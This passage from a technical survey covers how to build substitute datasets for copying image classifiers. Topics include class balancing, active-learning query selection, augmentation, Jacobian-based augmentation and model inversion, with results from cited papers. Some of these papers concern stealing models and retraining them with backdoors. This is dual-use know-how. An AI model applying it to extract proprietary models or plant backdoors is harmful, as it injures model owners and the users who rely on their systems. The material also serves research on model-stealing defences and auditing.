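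Balancing helped in every row, but only the noise rows isolate its effect, because their images come from one source. In the other rows, Nayak and colleagues filled the scarce classes from a second dataset, so the substitute was also trained on new kinds of image. Results in their supplement separate the two effects for CIFAR-10. Tiny ImageNet without balancing gave 66.9%, slightly more than the balanced mixture built on house numbers. Filling Tiny ImageNet's scarce classes with house numbers raised this to 70.6%. This suggests that most of the apparent 24-point gain from balancing the house numbers came from adding better photographs.

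Tiny ImageNet shares some classes with CIFAR-10, so Nayak and colleagues also tried mixtures with no shared classes. With augmentation, house numbers plus celebrity faces gave 75.9% accuracy, and adding fruit and vegetables gave 76.3%. Under the same conditions, the mixture with Tiny ImageNet gave 79.2% and the original images gave 81.8%. Overlapping classes therefore explain at most a small part of the result.

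Frank and Davis tested uneven class counts more closely. They took 20,000 images from one source and made two sets, a balanced one and a *long-tailed* one, in which a few classes have many images and most have few. They trained substitutes for the CIFAR-10 target with and without mixup, an augmentation that blends pairs of images.

| Source of the 20,000 images | Mixup | Long-tailed | Balanced | Gain |
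|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No | 91.85 | 93.12 | 1.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 94.36 | 95.07 | 0.71 |
| Shaders | No | 88.93 | 90.34 | 1.41 |
| Shaders | Yes | 91.39 | 92.32 | 0.93 |

Frank and Davis call equal representation "critical", although the gain was only about one point. They found a larger difference in another experiment. They trained a small target network to recognise the handwritten digits of MNIST with about 97% accuracy, and gave it a layer with only two features so that they could plot its decision regions. The target assigned shader images to all ten digits, and the substitute trained on them scored 92.89%. It assigned CIFAR-10 photographs to only some of the digits, and the substitute trained on those scored 38.78%, so using real photographs instead of synthetic shader images did not help here.

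In the long-tailed sets, the scarce classes still had some images, whereas in the digit experiment whole classes were missing. Nayak and colleagues measured the effect of missing classes directly by fixing the set at about 10,000 images and varying how many of the ten CIFAR-10 classes it covered.

| Classes covered | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute trained on original images | 19.6% | 34.5% | 46.1% | 58.9% | 71.2% |
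| Substitute trained on unrelated images | 23.4% | 26.5% | 32.1% | 39.1% | 44.4% |

A model that can predict only two of ten equally common classes cannot exceed 20% accuracy. Training on the original images gave accuracy close to this limit. Training on the unrelated images slightly exceeded it, so their soft labels must have carried some information about the eight absent classes. The gain was small, and accuracy rose with every added pair of classes even though each class then had fewer images. A builder with limited time should therefore fill the empty classes before making the class sizes exactly equal.

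Noise pools fail largely for this reason. In *A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks*, Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2019) sent images of random pixels to several target models. The MNIST model classified most of them as "6", and the CIFAR-10 model classified most as "frog". With 100,000 noise images and only the top label for each, their CIFAR-10 copy agreed with the target on 10.6% of test images. Frank and Davis got 69.24% accuracy from half as many noise images, but they had soft labels, balanced classes and heavy augmentation. Nayak and colleagues reached 67.4% with a different network after balancing and augmenting their noise images.

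Equal quotas may help even when the target model's original classes were unequal. Nayak and colleagues tested this by merging digits into two classes in a ratio of three to seven, and doing the same with clothing. Balanced substitute datasets beat random ones in ten of twelve comparisons. However, the test sets held both classes in equal numbers, so the result is little evidence of how balancing would affect a model used mostly on images from its more common class.

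If no available pool fills a class, someone with the model's weights can alter images until the model assigns them to that class. Frank and Davis used the target's gradients to alter each image slightly until its predicted class changed. They kept versions from just before and just after the change, plus others moved further into each class. With aircraft photographs as the pool for CIFAR-10, this raised the score from 11.39% to 88.14%. It helped little in the hardest case they tried, using satellite images to copy the aircraft classifier, where the score rose from 7.17% to 10.74%. Even the improved pools did worse than unaltered food photographs or shader images, so changing the pool is better when another one is available.

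Equal counts are the first of four criteria that Frank and Davis draw from their experiments. The second is that the images in each class should cover as much of that class's decision region as possible. The third is that the images should be complex and varied, and the fourth is that the data should include information about the boundaries between classes, either from soft labels or from images near a boundary. Replacing soft labels with hard ones made no real difference with CIFAR-10's own images (96.09% against 95.98%), but with shader images it lowered accuracy from 94.02% to 91.68%, a larger loss than the one from uneven classes.

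### Choosing images under a query budget

A builder who pays for each label cannot send the whole pool to the target model to see which images are worth having. *Active learning* avoids this by letting the half-trained substitute choose. Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *ACTIVETHIEF*, use the following loop:

1. Send a small random sample to the target model. They spend 10% of the budget on this and reserve another 20% for validation images.
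2. Train the substitute on the answers.
3. Run the rest of the pool through the substitute, which costs no queries.
4. Use the substitute's predictions to pick the next batch, and send that batch to the target model.
5. Retrain the substitute from scratch on everything labelled so far, and repeat until the budget runs out.

They compared several rules for the fourth step. *Uncertainty sampling* picks the images for which the substitute's probabilities have the highest entropy. *K-centre sampling* looks for variety instead. It picks the image whose probabilities are farthest from those of every image already labelled, adds it to the labelled group, and looks again. In symbols, it chooses

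x* = argmax_x min_m ‖q(x) − q(x_m)‖²

where q is the substitute's list of probabilities, x runs over the images not yet sent, and x_m over those already labelled.

The two rules can select different images. Suppose a three-class substitute assigns probabilities of (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.10, 0.80, 0.10) to the two images labelled so far, and three candidates remain.

| Candidate | Substitute's probabilities | Entropy | Squared distance to nearest labelled image |
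|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.85, 0.10, 0.05) | 0.75 bits | 0.005 |
| B | (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) | 1.58 bits | 0.331 |
| C | (0.05, 0.10, 0.85) | 0.75 bits | 1.055 |

Uncertainty sampling picks B and ranks A and C equally. K-centre sampling picks C, the only candidate that the substitute assigns with high confidence to the third class, which has no labelled image yet. Choosing images with varied predictions therefore also tends to fill empty classes. This works only if the substitute's predictions are roughly right, and they are least reliable in the early rounds.

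A third rule, DFAL, picks the images closest to the substitute's decision boundaries. It estimates each image's distance by computing the smallest alteration that would change the substitute's prediction. The altered images are never sent to the target model. Pal and colleagues point out that DFAL may choose many near-identical images close to the same part of a boundary, while k-centre sampling may choose varied images that add little to the substitute's training. They therefore used DFAL to make a shortlist and k-centre sampling to choose from it. Oliynyk and colleagues later adopted a slightly modified version of this combination.

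Pal and colleagues drew images from a pool of 100,000 shrunken ImageNet photographs and received only top labels. The table gives the copies' fidelity in per cent.

| Rule | CIFAR-10, 10,000 queries | CIFAR-10, 30,000 queries | Traffic signs, 10,000 queries | Traffic signs, 30,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.8 | 76.8 | 67.7 | 83.8 |
| Uncertainty | 63.4 | 76.8 | 67.3 | 85.5 |
| K-centre | 64.2 | 78.3 | 70.9 | 85.9 |
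| DFAL | 62.5 | 77.0 | 72.7 | 84.0 |
| DFAL, then k-centre | 61.5 | 78.4 | 70.8 | 86.7 |

On CIFAR-10, the best rule beat random choice by half a point with the small budget and by a point and a half with the large one. On the traffic signs, the gain was 3 to 5 points. The largest gains were on Fashion-MNIST's clothing pictures, which appear in the 2019 version of the work. With 30,000 queries on that dataset, random choice gave 71.6% and the combined rule gave 83.4%, close to the 84% from the full pool.

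Small differences in these results deserve little weight. On Fashion-MNIST, the combined rule's fidelity fell from 83.2% with 20,000 queries to 80.8% with 25,000. More labels should not make a copy worse, so chance can probably change fidelity by two points or more. On CIFAR-10 with 30,000 queries, all the rules are within two points of each other.

Using the target model's probabilities instead of only its top labels improved results more than choosing images carefully did. With probabilities, 10,000 queries gave 77.3% on CIFAR-10, about the same as 30,000 randomly chosen images with top labels. On the traffic signs, probabilities raised the result for 10,000 queries from 72.7% to 86.9%.

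Jindal, Goyal and colleagues argue in *Army of Thieves* that a single substitute is a poor basis for choosing which images to send. They train five networks of different designs and combine their predictions using one of two rules. The first averages the networks' predicted probabilities and picks the images with the highest entropy. The second uses only each network's top label and computes entropy from the share of networks that chose each label. If four networks predict "ship" and one predicts "truck", the shares are 0.8 and 0.2 and the entropy is 0.72 bits. If all five agree, the entropy is zero and the image stays in the pool.

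One experiment used 30,000 queries from the full ImageNet pool to copy a ResNet-34 classifier for CIFAR-10. Choosing images at random gave 75.6% accuracy, while two of the older selection rules, uncertainty and k-centre sampling, each gave 74.2%. Choosing images on which five networks disagreed, then having those networks vote on each prediction, gave 82.9%.

Most of that gain seems to come from stronger networks rather than the choice of images. One of the five networks, EfficientNet-B2, reached 87.6% alone, better than the whole group. The network with the same design as the target reached at most 74.2%, which is below random selection with a single network of that design. On the other three tasks, this network's best score beat random selection by 0.4 to 2.5 points.

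This fits a broader argument by Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (*Beyond Labeling Oracles*, 2023) that access to in-distribution images matters more than any policy for choosing queries. They count the labelled points needed to locate a boundary like the one in the apple-and-pear example. Two are enough if the boundary is straight everywhere. If it bends outside the region that matters, a copier who doesn't know where that region lies needs at least six, or ten if there are more bends. No selection rule can help if every image in the pool lies beyond the bends.

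### Confident images and noisy ones

Other methods rank images by the target model's confidence. The reasoning is that an image with a 0.98 probability for one class resembles something the model learned, while the label of an image with a top probability of 0.35 may be almost arbitrary.

The drawback is that a confident soft label is nearly a hard label. *Explicit and Implicit Knowledge Distillation via Unlabeled Data* (2023) describes this conflict between confidence and information, and sets an adaptive threshold meant to exclude images with too little of either. *Learning with Less* (2024), which concerns text classifiers, resolves it by keeping examples on which the teacher is confident and the student is still uncertain, so that the label is probably correct and the student can learn from it. The idea also applies to images, but the selection has to be updated during training because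 the student's uncertainty changes.

Choosing images by confidence can also make the classes less balanced. After spending their query budget, Jindal and colleagues labelled some of the remaining photographs with their own five networks. They kept an image only if all five gave the same label with high confidence, and took at most 100 images per class. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy slightly for the group chosen by disagreement, from 82.9% to 83.1%. It lowered accuracy from 64.8% to 62.6% on a task with 256 kinds of object, and from 33.3% to 30.8% on one with 200 bird species. Jindal and colleagues attribute these drops to class imbalance. They say the networks were most confident about classes that already had many labelled images, so the new images mostly added to those classes and the networks forgot some of what they had learned about the rest.

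*Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks* (2025) reports the same imbalance in labels collected with unrelated images, and applies a confidence threshold to its free pseudo-labels. When classes are imbalanced, a single threshold for all of them is risky because it may remove a scarce class entirely. Ranking images within each class is safer. *Sampling to Distill* (2023) scores each image on the target's confidence, whether the image is an outlier among those with the same predicted class, and how crowded that class already is. The outlier score matters because a network can be confident about an image that resembles nothing in its training set.

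### Removing near-duplicates

Pools gathered from the web contain many pictures that are almost the same, and training on all of them wastes time. The filter that Lv, Yue and colleagues built for *A Data-free Backdoor Injection Approach in Neural Networks* removes an image only if it resembles another both to the eye and to the target model. For two images x and y, with logits f(x) and f(y), the similarity is

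s(x, y) = cos(x, y) · cos(f(x), f(y))

The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. Two street scenes with an image similarity of 0.9 and a logit similarity of 0.95 score 0.86, so one of them is probably redundant. If their logit similarity is only 0.2, the score falls to 0.18 and both are worth keeping, because the target model gives them very different outputs even though their pixels are similar.

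Comparing every pair in a large pool takes too long. A pool of 162,770 images has about 13 billion pairs. Lv and colleagues therefore compare images only within batches, which for batches of 500, say, would leave about 41 million pairs. The steps are:

1. Compute the target model's logits for every image.
2. Shuffle the pool and divide it into batches.
3. In each batch, pick one image at random as the current image and take it out of the batch.
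4. Find the remaining image least similar to the current one, keep it, and make it the new current image.
5. Repeat the fourth step until the batch has supplied its share. To discard 90% of the pool, for example, a batch of 500 supplies 50 images.

The batches do not depend on one another, so a computer can process them in parallel, but duplicates in different batches are both kept. The fourth step also compares candidates only with the latest choice, so the third image kept may closely resemble the first. K-centre sampling avoids this by checking each candidate against everything already chosen, which requires more comparisons. The formula can also score two images as similar when they are opposites in both respects. This can happen if the builder stores pixel values as positive and negative numbers around an average, because both cosines can then be negative, making their product positive.

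Lv and colleagues measured the effect while inserting backdoors into two large ImageNet classifiers, using celebrity face photos as the pool. The table gives the modified models' accuracy on their original task and the hours of fine-tuning.

| Share of the pool removed | ViT accuracy | ViT time | RegNetY accuracy | RegNetY time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.68% | 71.9 h | 80.03% | 74.2 h |
| 50% | 78.75% | 32.0 h | 80.05% | 35.6 h |
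| 75% | 78.88% | 17.0 h | 80.01% | 16.1 h |
| 90% | 78.72% | 5.3 h | 79.98% | 6.0 h |
| 98% | 78.59% | 1.2 h | 79.92% | 1.1 h |

Removing 98% of the images left about 3,255 and lowered accuracy by around a tenth of a point, and the filter took less than half a minute to run. The backdoor worked equally well throughout. Lv and colleagues did not try a random 2% of the same pool, so the table doesn't show whether the filter helped or the job just needed few images. A pool of only faces may be so repetitive that any small sample would have worked.

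The result also doesn't apply to copying. Lv and colleagues were fine-tuning a model that already had the right weights, whereas someone copying a model trains a new one and needs many more images. In Pal and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, every selection rule scored 13 to 17 points lower with 10,000 queries than with 30,000.

A builder who uses the filter should apply it before balancing. Balancing fills the scarce classes with repeated images, and exact copies always have a similarity of 1, so filtering afterwards would tend to remove them. The filter also removes images without regard to class counts, so the builder needs to recompute the class histogram after filtering.

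Repetition can make that histogram misleading. If a class has only 40 images, the builder can repeat each one 125 times to fill a quota of 5,000. If every other class also fills its quota, the normalised entropy is 1, but the substitute still trains on only 40 different pictures of that class and may memorise them without learning what distinguishes the class from others. Recording the number of distinct images in each class reveals the problem. Lowering the quota for every class would reduce the repetition but discard useful images from other classes, so builders usually keep the repeats and alter each one.

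## Augmenting the images

*Augmentation* means training on altered copies of an image, such as crops, rotations and recoloured versions. It can turn a class with 40 pictures into thousands of training examples, but the builder has to choose a label for each copy.

### Keeping the old label or querying again

*Label-preserving augmentation* labels an altered copy with the target model's answer for the original image. It needs no extra queries, but the label is right only if the target would give the same answer for the copy. For example, a crop from a photograph of a dog on a beach may contain only sand, and mirroring a "keep left" sign turns it into "keep right". *Relabelled augmentation* sends each altered copy to the target model and uses the new answer as its label. The label then always matches the target's behaviour, but each copy requires a query.

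Suppose a builder has 10,000 images and wants 20 altered copies of each, and the alterations change the target's top label 15% of the time.

| | Queries | Wrong labels among the 200,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old label | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Query the target again | 210,000 | 0 |

The 15% is invented, but a builder can estimate the real figure to within about three percentage points by sending the target a random sample of 500 altered copies.

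Beyer, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge distillation*, compared two ways of training a ResNet-50 to copy a 152-layer network. One of their tasks had only 1,020 training photographs, of 102 kinds of flower, and they trained for 10,000 passes over them. In some runs they computed the large network's answer once per photograph and trained the small network on fresh crops. In others, they gave both networks the same fresh crop each time. Stored answers led to a lower training loss but worse accuracy on new photographs, a sign that the small network had memorised those answers. Accuracy was still worse when they averaged the stored answer over 1,000 crops. Giving the two networks different crops of the same photograph also worked less well than giving them the same crop.

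Beyer and colleagues ran the large network on their own machines, so getting new answers took only computing time. A builder who pays per query can compromise by making a fixed number of altered copies of each image, querying each copy once and reusing the answers.

### Crops, rotations, colours and blends

Cropping keeps part of a picture and enlarges it to the size the model accepts, which changes the scale of objects and removes their surroundings. Rotation leaves blank corners unless the builder trims the result. Colour changes usually multiply or shift the pixel values. Reducing brightness to 80%, for example, turns a pixel with red, green and blue values of (200, 100, 50) into (160, 80, 40).

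*Mixup* blends two whole images, x₁ and x₂, pixel by pixel:

x̃ = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂

Here λ is a random number between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.7, a pixel that is (200, 40, 40) in one image and (40, 160, 80) in the other becomes (152, 76, 52). Ordinary training blends the labels in the same proportions. The table shows the blended soft labels for a cat and a truck, along with an invented example of what the target model might return for the blended image.

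| | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target's answer for the first image | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Target's answer for the second image | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Blend of the two answers | 0.645 | 0.071 | 0.284 |
| Target's answer for the blended image | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

The last two rows differ because a network's output does not change linearly between two images. For a substitute dataset, the last row gives the correct label, and the row above it gives a guess that saves a query.

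Mixup usually draws λ from a distribution that favours values near 0 or 1, so that one image dominates. Beyer and colleagues drew λ uniformly between 0 and 1 and had the large network label the blends. On ImageNet, 1,200 passes of training this way gave the same accuracy as 4,800 passes with identical crops alone, although it did slightly worse in short runs.

A related method, *CutMix*, pastes a rectangle from one image into another instead of blending them.

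### Why abstract images tolerate strong changes

In ordinary training, alterations to an image must leave its true label correct. Turning a handwritten 6 upside down and still labelling it a 6 trains the network on an error. Frank and Davis argue that this restriction disappears when the aim is to match a target network's outputs, especially with shader images, which have no true label. The target's output for any image, however distorted, is a valid example of how the target behaves.

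This argument holds only if the builder queries the target model again with the augmented image, because inverting the colours of a green swirl may change the model's prediction from "frog" to "airplane".

Frank and Davis measured the effect of augmentation by copying their ResNet-50 classifier for CIFAR-10 into a ResNet-18 at four levels of alteration:

- *None* leaves the images as they are.
- *Standard* crops and flips each image and applies two operations picked at random from a fixed list.
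- *High* applies four such operations and adds elastic warping and colour inversion.
- *Extreme* applies eight stronger operations and also erases random patches.

The table gives the substitute's accuracy in per cent.

| Augmentation | CIFAR-10 images | CIFAR-10 images, mixup | Shaders | Shaders, mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.33 | 95.00 | 31.84 | 92.20 |
| Standard | 95.46 | 95.98 | 91.14 | 93.39 |
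| High | 95.86 | 95.69 | 93.37 | 94.02 |
| Extreme | 93.43 | 94.04 | 92.80 | 93.95 |

Unaltered shader images reached only 31.84%, but high augmentation and mixup together raised this to 94.02%. Either mixup or standard augmentation alone was enough to pass 91%. The substitute was trained on the same 50,000 images 400 times, so it could probably memorise the answers if the images weren't altered.

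Extreme augmentation reduced accuracy with the CIFAR-10 images. With mixup, it fell from 95.98% at the standard level to 94.04%, almost the same as with shader images. Frank and Davis conclude that such heavy distortion makes the original images out-of-distribution. The shader images were already out-of-distribution, and accuracy with them barely fell.

Someone paying a dollar per thousand queries would spend $20,000 to get these gains by labelling every altered image over 400 passes. The experiment does not show how much of the improvement would remain if the builder kept the old labels.

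Strong augmentation also makes the target's answers harder to learn. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-56 substitutes to imitate either one ResNet-56 network or a group of them, using the original CIFAR-100 images. With only crops and flips, the substitutes agreed with their targets almost perfectly on the training images. Adding rotation, vertical flips or colour changes reduced agreement to between 80% and 90%. Combining all three reduced it to about 60% when the target was a single network, even though the substitute had the same design and so could in principle have matched it exactly.

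Poor agreement during training did not always mean poor fidelity on test images, where the combined alterations did better than some milder ones. For a target made of five networks, crops and flips gave 84.5% fidelity and mixup gave the most, 86%, while adding noise or unrelated images lowered it. Stanton and colleagues also trained substitutes to imitate a different, independently trained target, and these often agreed with the first target nearly as well as the substitutes trained to imitate it. Much of the measured fidelity therefore came from both networks being right about the same images, so an auditor should not treat all of it as evidence of copying.

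### A whole dataset from one photograph

Asano and Saeed (2021), in *The Augmented Image Prior*, used augmentation to build an entire substitute dataset from a single picture. They made each training image as follows:

1. Cut out a square at random, with sides half as long as the picture's shorter side.
2. Crop a random part of that square, covering anything from 0.2% to 100% of its area, and resize it to 1.42 times the final width.
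3. Rotate and slant the result by up to 30 degrees.
4. Flip it vertically half the time, and horizontally half the time.
5. Keep only the central square, at the final size.
6. Half the time, change the brightness, contrast and saturation by up to 40% and shift the hue slightly.

The factor of 1.42 is about √2, which lets a square rotate by any angle without blank corners reaching its central part. One of the pictures shows a busy city street and measures 2,560 by 1,920 pixels. The initial square from it is 960 pixels wide, and the smallest crop is about 43 pixels wide. Fitting that crop to an ImageNet classifier's input enlarges it about sevenfold, so a training image may show part of a shop sign or the edge of a window.

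During training, Asano and Saeed altered the crops again, mainly with CutMix, and gave the same altered image to both networks. The table shows how accurate the substitutes were, in per cent, with different source pictures.

| Source picture | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 69.30 | 19.50 |
| Galaxies photographed by the Hubble telescope | 88.18 | 39.68 |
| A bridge | 92.24 | 57.87 |
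| A city street | 93.13 | 64.85 |
| A scene full of animals | 93.28 | 66.12 |

The original training images gave 95.00% and 76.26% with the same pair of networks. Crowded, detailed pictures worked best. In a test of 23 more pictures, those with larger compressed files tended to give better results, but file size is a loose guide. The 7.2-megabyte Hubble picture was far less useful than the 267-kilobyte animal scene.

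The choice of augmentations during training also mattered. On CIFAR-100, crops and flips alone gave 55.05%. Adding mixup raised this to 63.50%, and adding CutMix instead raised it to 68.69%.

On ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a substitute trained from random weights on crops of the street reached 69.0% accuracy, close to the 69.5% of its target, a ResNet-18. The substitute was much larger than the target. It was a ResNet-50 with twice the usual width, and an ordinary ResNet-50 reached 66.2%. When the target was itself a ResNet-50, the copy reached only 55.5%, so the close match did not extend to a stronger target. With top labels alone, even the double-width substitute reached only 43.8%.

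With a ResNet-50 as the target, crops of the street gave 45.6% accuracy after 50 passes, and crops of 1,000 ImageNet photographs gave 50.9%. Asano and Saeed report that the street crops did better, but they compare street results from the ResNet-18 target with results for the photographs from a ResNet-50. Using the same 1,000 photographs without this cropping procedure gave 62.5%, so a builder with a thousand varied photographs should keep most of each picture in view. With only ten photographs, the procedure raised accuracy after 20 passes from 13.3% to 27.3%.

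The copy fell furthest behind its target on classes that differ only in fine details. Nine of the ten ImageNet classes with the largest accuracy gaps, 20 to 34 points, were dog breeds. The number of crops the target had assigned to a class did not predict the copy's accuracy on that class, which suggests that soft labels can partly make up for an uneven distribution of crops across classes.

Frank and Davis reran the method with a ResNet-34 target and a ResNet-18 substitute. On CIFAR-100, the single animal scene gave 71.01%, shader images 73.86% and photographs from Tiny ImageNet 76.24%. A single picture can therefore work as the source when nothing else is available. Yu and colleagues' watermarking method also starts from one picture.

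Asano and Saeed's method reduces the number of images needed but not the number of queries, because 1,000 passes over 50,000 crops, with new alterations each time, would require 50 million predictions from the model.

### Moving images along a gradient

All the alterations above are random. *Jacobian-based augmentation*, which Papernot and colleagues introduced in 2016, uses a partly trained substitute to decide how to change each image. The Jacobian is the table of derivatives that shows how each of a network's outputs responds to each pixel. The method works like this:

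1. Collect a few images for each class and query the target for their top labels.
2. Train a substitute on them.
3. For each image, compute how the substitute's probability for the target's label would change if each pixel became slightly brighter.
4. Make a new image by moving every pixel a fixed distance in the direction that raises that probability.
5. Query the target for the new images' labels, add them to the dataset, retrain the substitute and repeat.

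If c is the target's label for image x, and q_c is the substitute's probability for that class, the new image is

x′ = x + s · sign(∂q_c/∂x)

where s is the step size. Suppose three pixels have derivatives of 0.02, −0.5 and 0.001. With a step of 0.1, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, the pixels change by +0.1, −0.1 and +0.1. Only the signs matter, so the pixel with the tiny derivative moves as far as the others.

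Later papers often write the formula with the gradient of the loss instead. Because the loss is −log q_c, its gradient has the opposite sign, and the image moves towards a decision boundary rather than deeper into its class. Papernot and colleagues found that switching the direction every few rounds produced a better copy. They suggest that repeated steps in one direction push pixels beyond their permitted range, where the program has to clip them.

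Each round doubles the dataset, so n starting images become n · 2^r after r rounds. To limit the number of queries, Papernot and colleagues let the set double for the first few rounds and then altered only a fixed number of randomly chosen images in each later round. With 100 starting images, six rounds of doubling require 6,400 queries, while three rounds of doubling followed by three rounds of 400 new images require 2,000.

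Papernot and colleagues' best-known experiment used a digit classifier that they had trained through their own account at MetaMind, an online service that returned only top labels. The classifier was 94.97% accurate. They drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad as starting images, and after six rounds their substitute was 67.00% accurate. A second substitute, which started from 150 images in MNIST's test set, was 81.20% accurate. The substitutes were meant for altering test images so that MetaMind's classifier would misclassify them, rather than for reading digits accurately. The classifier misclassified 78.72% of the images altered using the trackpad substitute and 84.24% of those altered using the other. The researchers reported the results to MetaMind.

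Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) point out in *PRADA* that if the substitute changes little between rounds, this method's new images begin to overlap with earlier ones and add no information. They tried taking several smaller steps towards a randomly chosen class and, much more simply, shifting each colour channel of the whole image by a fixed amount, up or down at random. With about 100,000 queries, the substitute's agreement with a digit classifier was 0.960 using one gradient step per round and 0.889 using colour shifts. On traffic signs, colour shifts did better, with 0.639 against 0.396 for gradient steps. Juuti and colleagues suspect this is because the sign photographs differed widely in contrast, which colour shifts imitate well.

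In *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* (October 2026), Moshruba and Parsa repeated the comparison on conventional networks and on *spiking networks*, whose units exchange brief pulses over a series of time steps. They started from 100 images, allowed 102,400 queries and received only the top label for each. The table shows the copies' percentage fidelity on test images, with the conventional target before the slash and the spiking target after it.

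| Alteration | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 96.1 / 90.3 | 77.5 / 77.8 | 24.4 / 26.9 |
| Five small steps away from the current label | 87.0 / 90.9 | 78.7 / 77.1 | 22.6 / 28.9 |
| Eleven small steps towards a random class | 98.4 / 91.3 | 80.7 / 79.2 | 24.9 / 38.2 |
| Random colour shift | 83.4 / 88.1 | 72.8 / 73.5 | 30.7 / 35.4 |

The spiking networks turned each image into random pulses, so the same image could receive different labels on different queries. On CIFAR-10 test images, the spiking target returned its most frequent label only about 81% of the time. A single query of an altered image may therefore return an unreliable label. In further runs on MNIST with one gradient step per round, fidelity to the spiking target peaked at 89.6% after 12,800 queries, then fell to 85.9%, possibly because noisy labels accumulated as the altered images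 drifted from real digits.

Moshruba and Parsa also tried querying each MNIST image five times and keeping the most common label. Fidelity stayed at about 90%, but the copy became more useful for attacks. The success rate of images altered to make the spiking target output a chosen class rose from 1.9% to 12.0%, about the same as for the conventional target. The randomness had made such attacks require more queries but had not prevented them.

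None of the four methods copied either CIFAR-10 classifier well. Pal and colleagues had reached 63.8% fidelity on CIFAR-10 using 10,000 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs and only the target's top labels. That is about twice the best result the four methods achieved on a conventional target, with a tenth of the queries. The networks differed, but the gap is large enough to suggest that querying varied photographs works better than querying repeated alterations of a hundred starting images.

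## Recovering class patterns from the model

Augmentation makes more pictures from those a class already has, so it can't fill a class to which the target model assigns no pictures. Someone who has the model's weights can instead compute a class pattern, which shows what the model responds to in that class. Security researchers call this *model inversion*. The program keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels, which is the reverse of ordinary training.

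### Adjusting pixels to raise a score

The program starts from random noise or some neutral picture x and searches for the image that maximises

J(x) = z_c(x) − λV(x)

Here z_c is the logit for class c, V measures how much neighbouring pixels differ, and λ weights this smoothness penalty. Without the penalty, the image tends to fill with sharp speckles that raise the score but rarely occur in photographs. At each step, the program computes the gradient of J with respect to the pixel values and changes them slightly in that direction.

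Suppose a classifier takes images made of three pixels in a row, x₁, x₂ and x₃. Its cat score is 2x₁ − x₂ + x₃ and its dog score is 2x₃. The roughness V is (x₁ − x₂)² + (x₂ − x₃)², λ is 1 and the step size is 0.1.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Cat score | Roughness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting image | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.10 | 0.020 |
| Gradient of the cat score | +2 | −1 | +1 | | |
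| Gradient of the roughness | +0.2 | −0.4 | +0.2 | | |
| Gradient of J | +1.8 | −0.6 | +0.8 | | |
| Image after one step | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.58 | 1.60 | 0.173 |
| Same step without the penalty | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.70 | 0.250 |

The penalty lowers the cat score by 0.1 and the roughness by almost a third. Without the penalty, repeated steps from any starting image end at (1, 0, 1) when pixels are limited to values between 0 and 1. This linear classifier therefore has only one pattern per class. A deep network's scores have many peaks, so different starting images lead to different patterns, though these may look much alike.

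Raising the cat *probability* instead leads to (1, 0, 0), because darkening the third pixel lowers the dog score more than the cat score. The cat probability is 0.88 there and 0.73 at (1, 0, 1), but the cat score is 2 instead of 3. In *Ask, Acquire, and Attack*, Mopuri, Uppala and Babu (2018) warn that in real networks, too, a program can raise a class's probability just by lowering the other classes' scores. They therefore raise the logit, which they say gives clearer patterns.

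### Reconstructing a training set

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, needed images for retraining a downloaded face recogniser with a backdoor. They averaged a large number of public face photographs and used the result as the starting image, which shortened the search because it already looked like a face. They then changed the pixels to reduce (1 − p_c)², where p_c is the model's probability for the chosen person, until p_c was close to 1. After each step, they replaced the image x with a smoother image y that minimised

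½ Σ_n (x_n − y_n)² + λV(y)

The first term keeps y close to x. When the process was repeated for every person the model could recognize, most of the images looked nothing like that person.

Retraining with the reconstructed images still preserved most of the model's original ability. The unmodified model was about 78% accurate on the original photographs. After retraining, its accuracy was 71.4% when Liu and colleagues had smoothed the images and 69.7% when they had not.

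Reconstruction was by far the slowest part of the work. On a laptop, it took about 5,000 minutes for the face recogniser, or three and a half days, although the paper's text gives the time as "nearly a day". The retraining took 218 minutes. Reconstructing data took 400 minutes for a speech recogniser and 350 for an age classifier. The time needed grows with the number of classes, and *A Data-free Backdoor Injection Approach in Neural Networks* cites it as a reason to use public images instead.

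Mopuri and colleagues call their patterns *class impressions*. They needed substitutes for photographs to compute a single faint noise pattern that makes a classifier mislabel most images. They started each impression from random pixels and slightly rotated, rescaled, cropped and recoloured it throughout the search so that it would not depend on exact pixel positions. They also drew a random confidence between 0.55 and 0.99 for each image and stopped when the model reached it, which gave a mixture of easy and hard examples. Ten starting images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes gave 10,000 impressions. They did not try to make these look natural, but some contain recognisable parts of the object, repeated in several places and at several angles.

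### Asking for varied probabilities

A class impression aims at one class and ignores how the model divides the remaining probability. Nayak, Mopuri and colleagues (2019), in *Zero-Shot Knowledge Distillation in Deep Networks*, choose a complete soft label first and then compute an image that produces it. They call these images *data impressions* and make them as follows:

1. Take the last-layer weights for each class, w_i, as a template of that class.
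2. Compute the similarity of every pair of classes as the cosine of their templates, w_i · w_j / (‖w_i‖ ‖w_j‖), and rescale each class's similarities to between 0 and 1.
3. Use the similarities for class k as the parameters of a *Dirichlet distribution*, a standard way to draw random lists of probabilities that add up to 1.
4. Draw a list, start from noise, and adjust the pixels until the target model's output matches the list.

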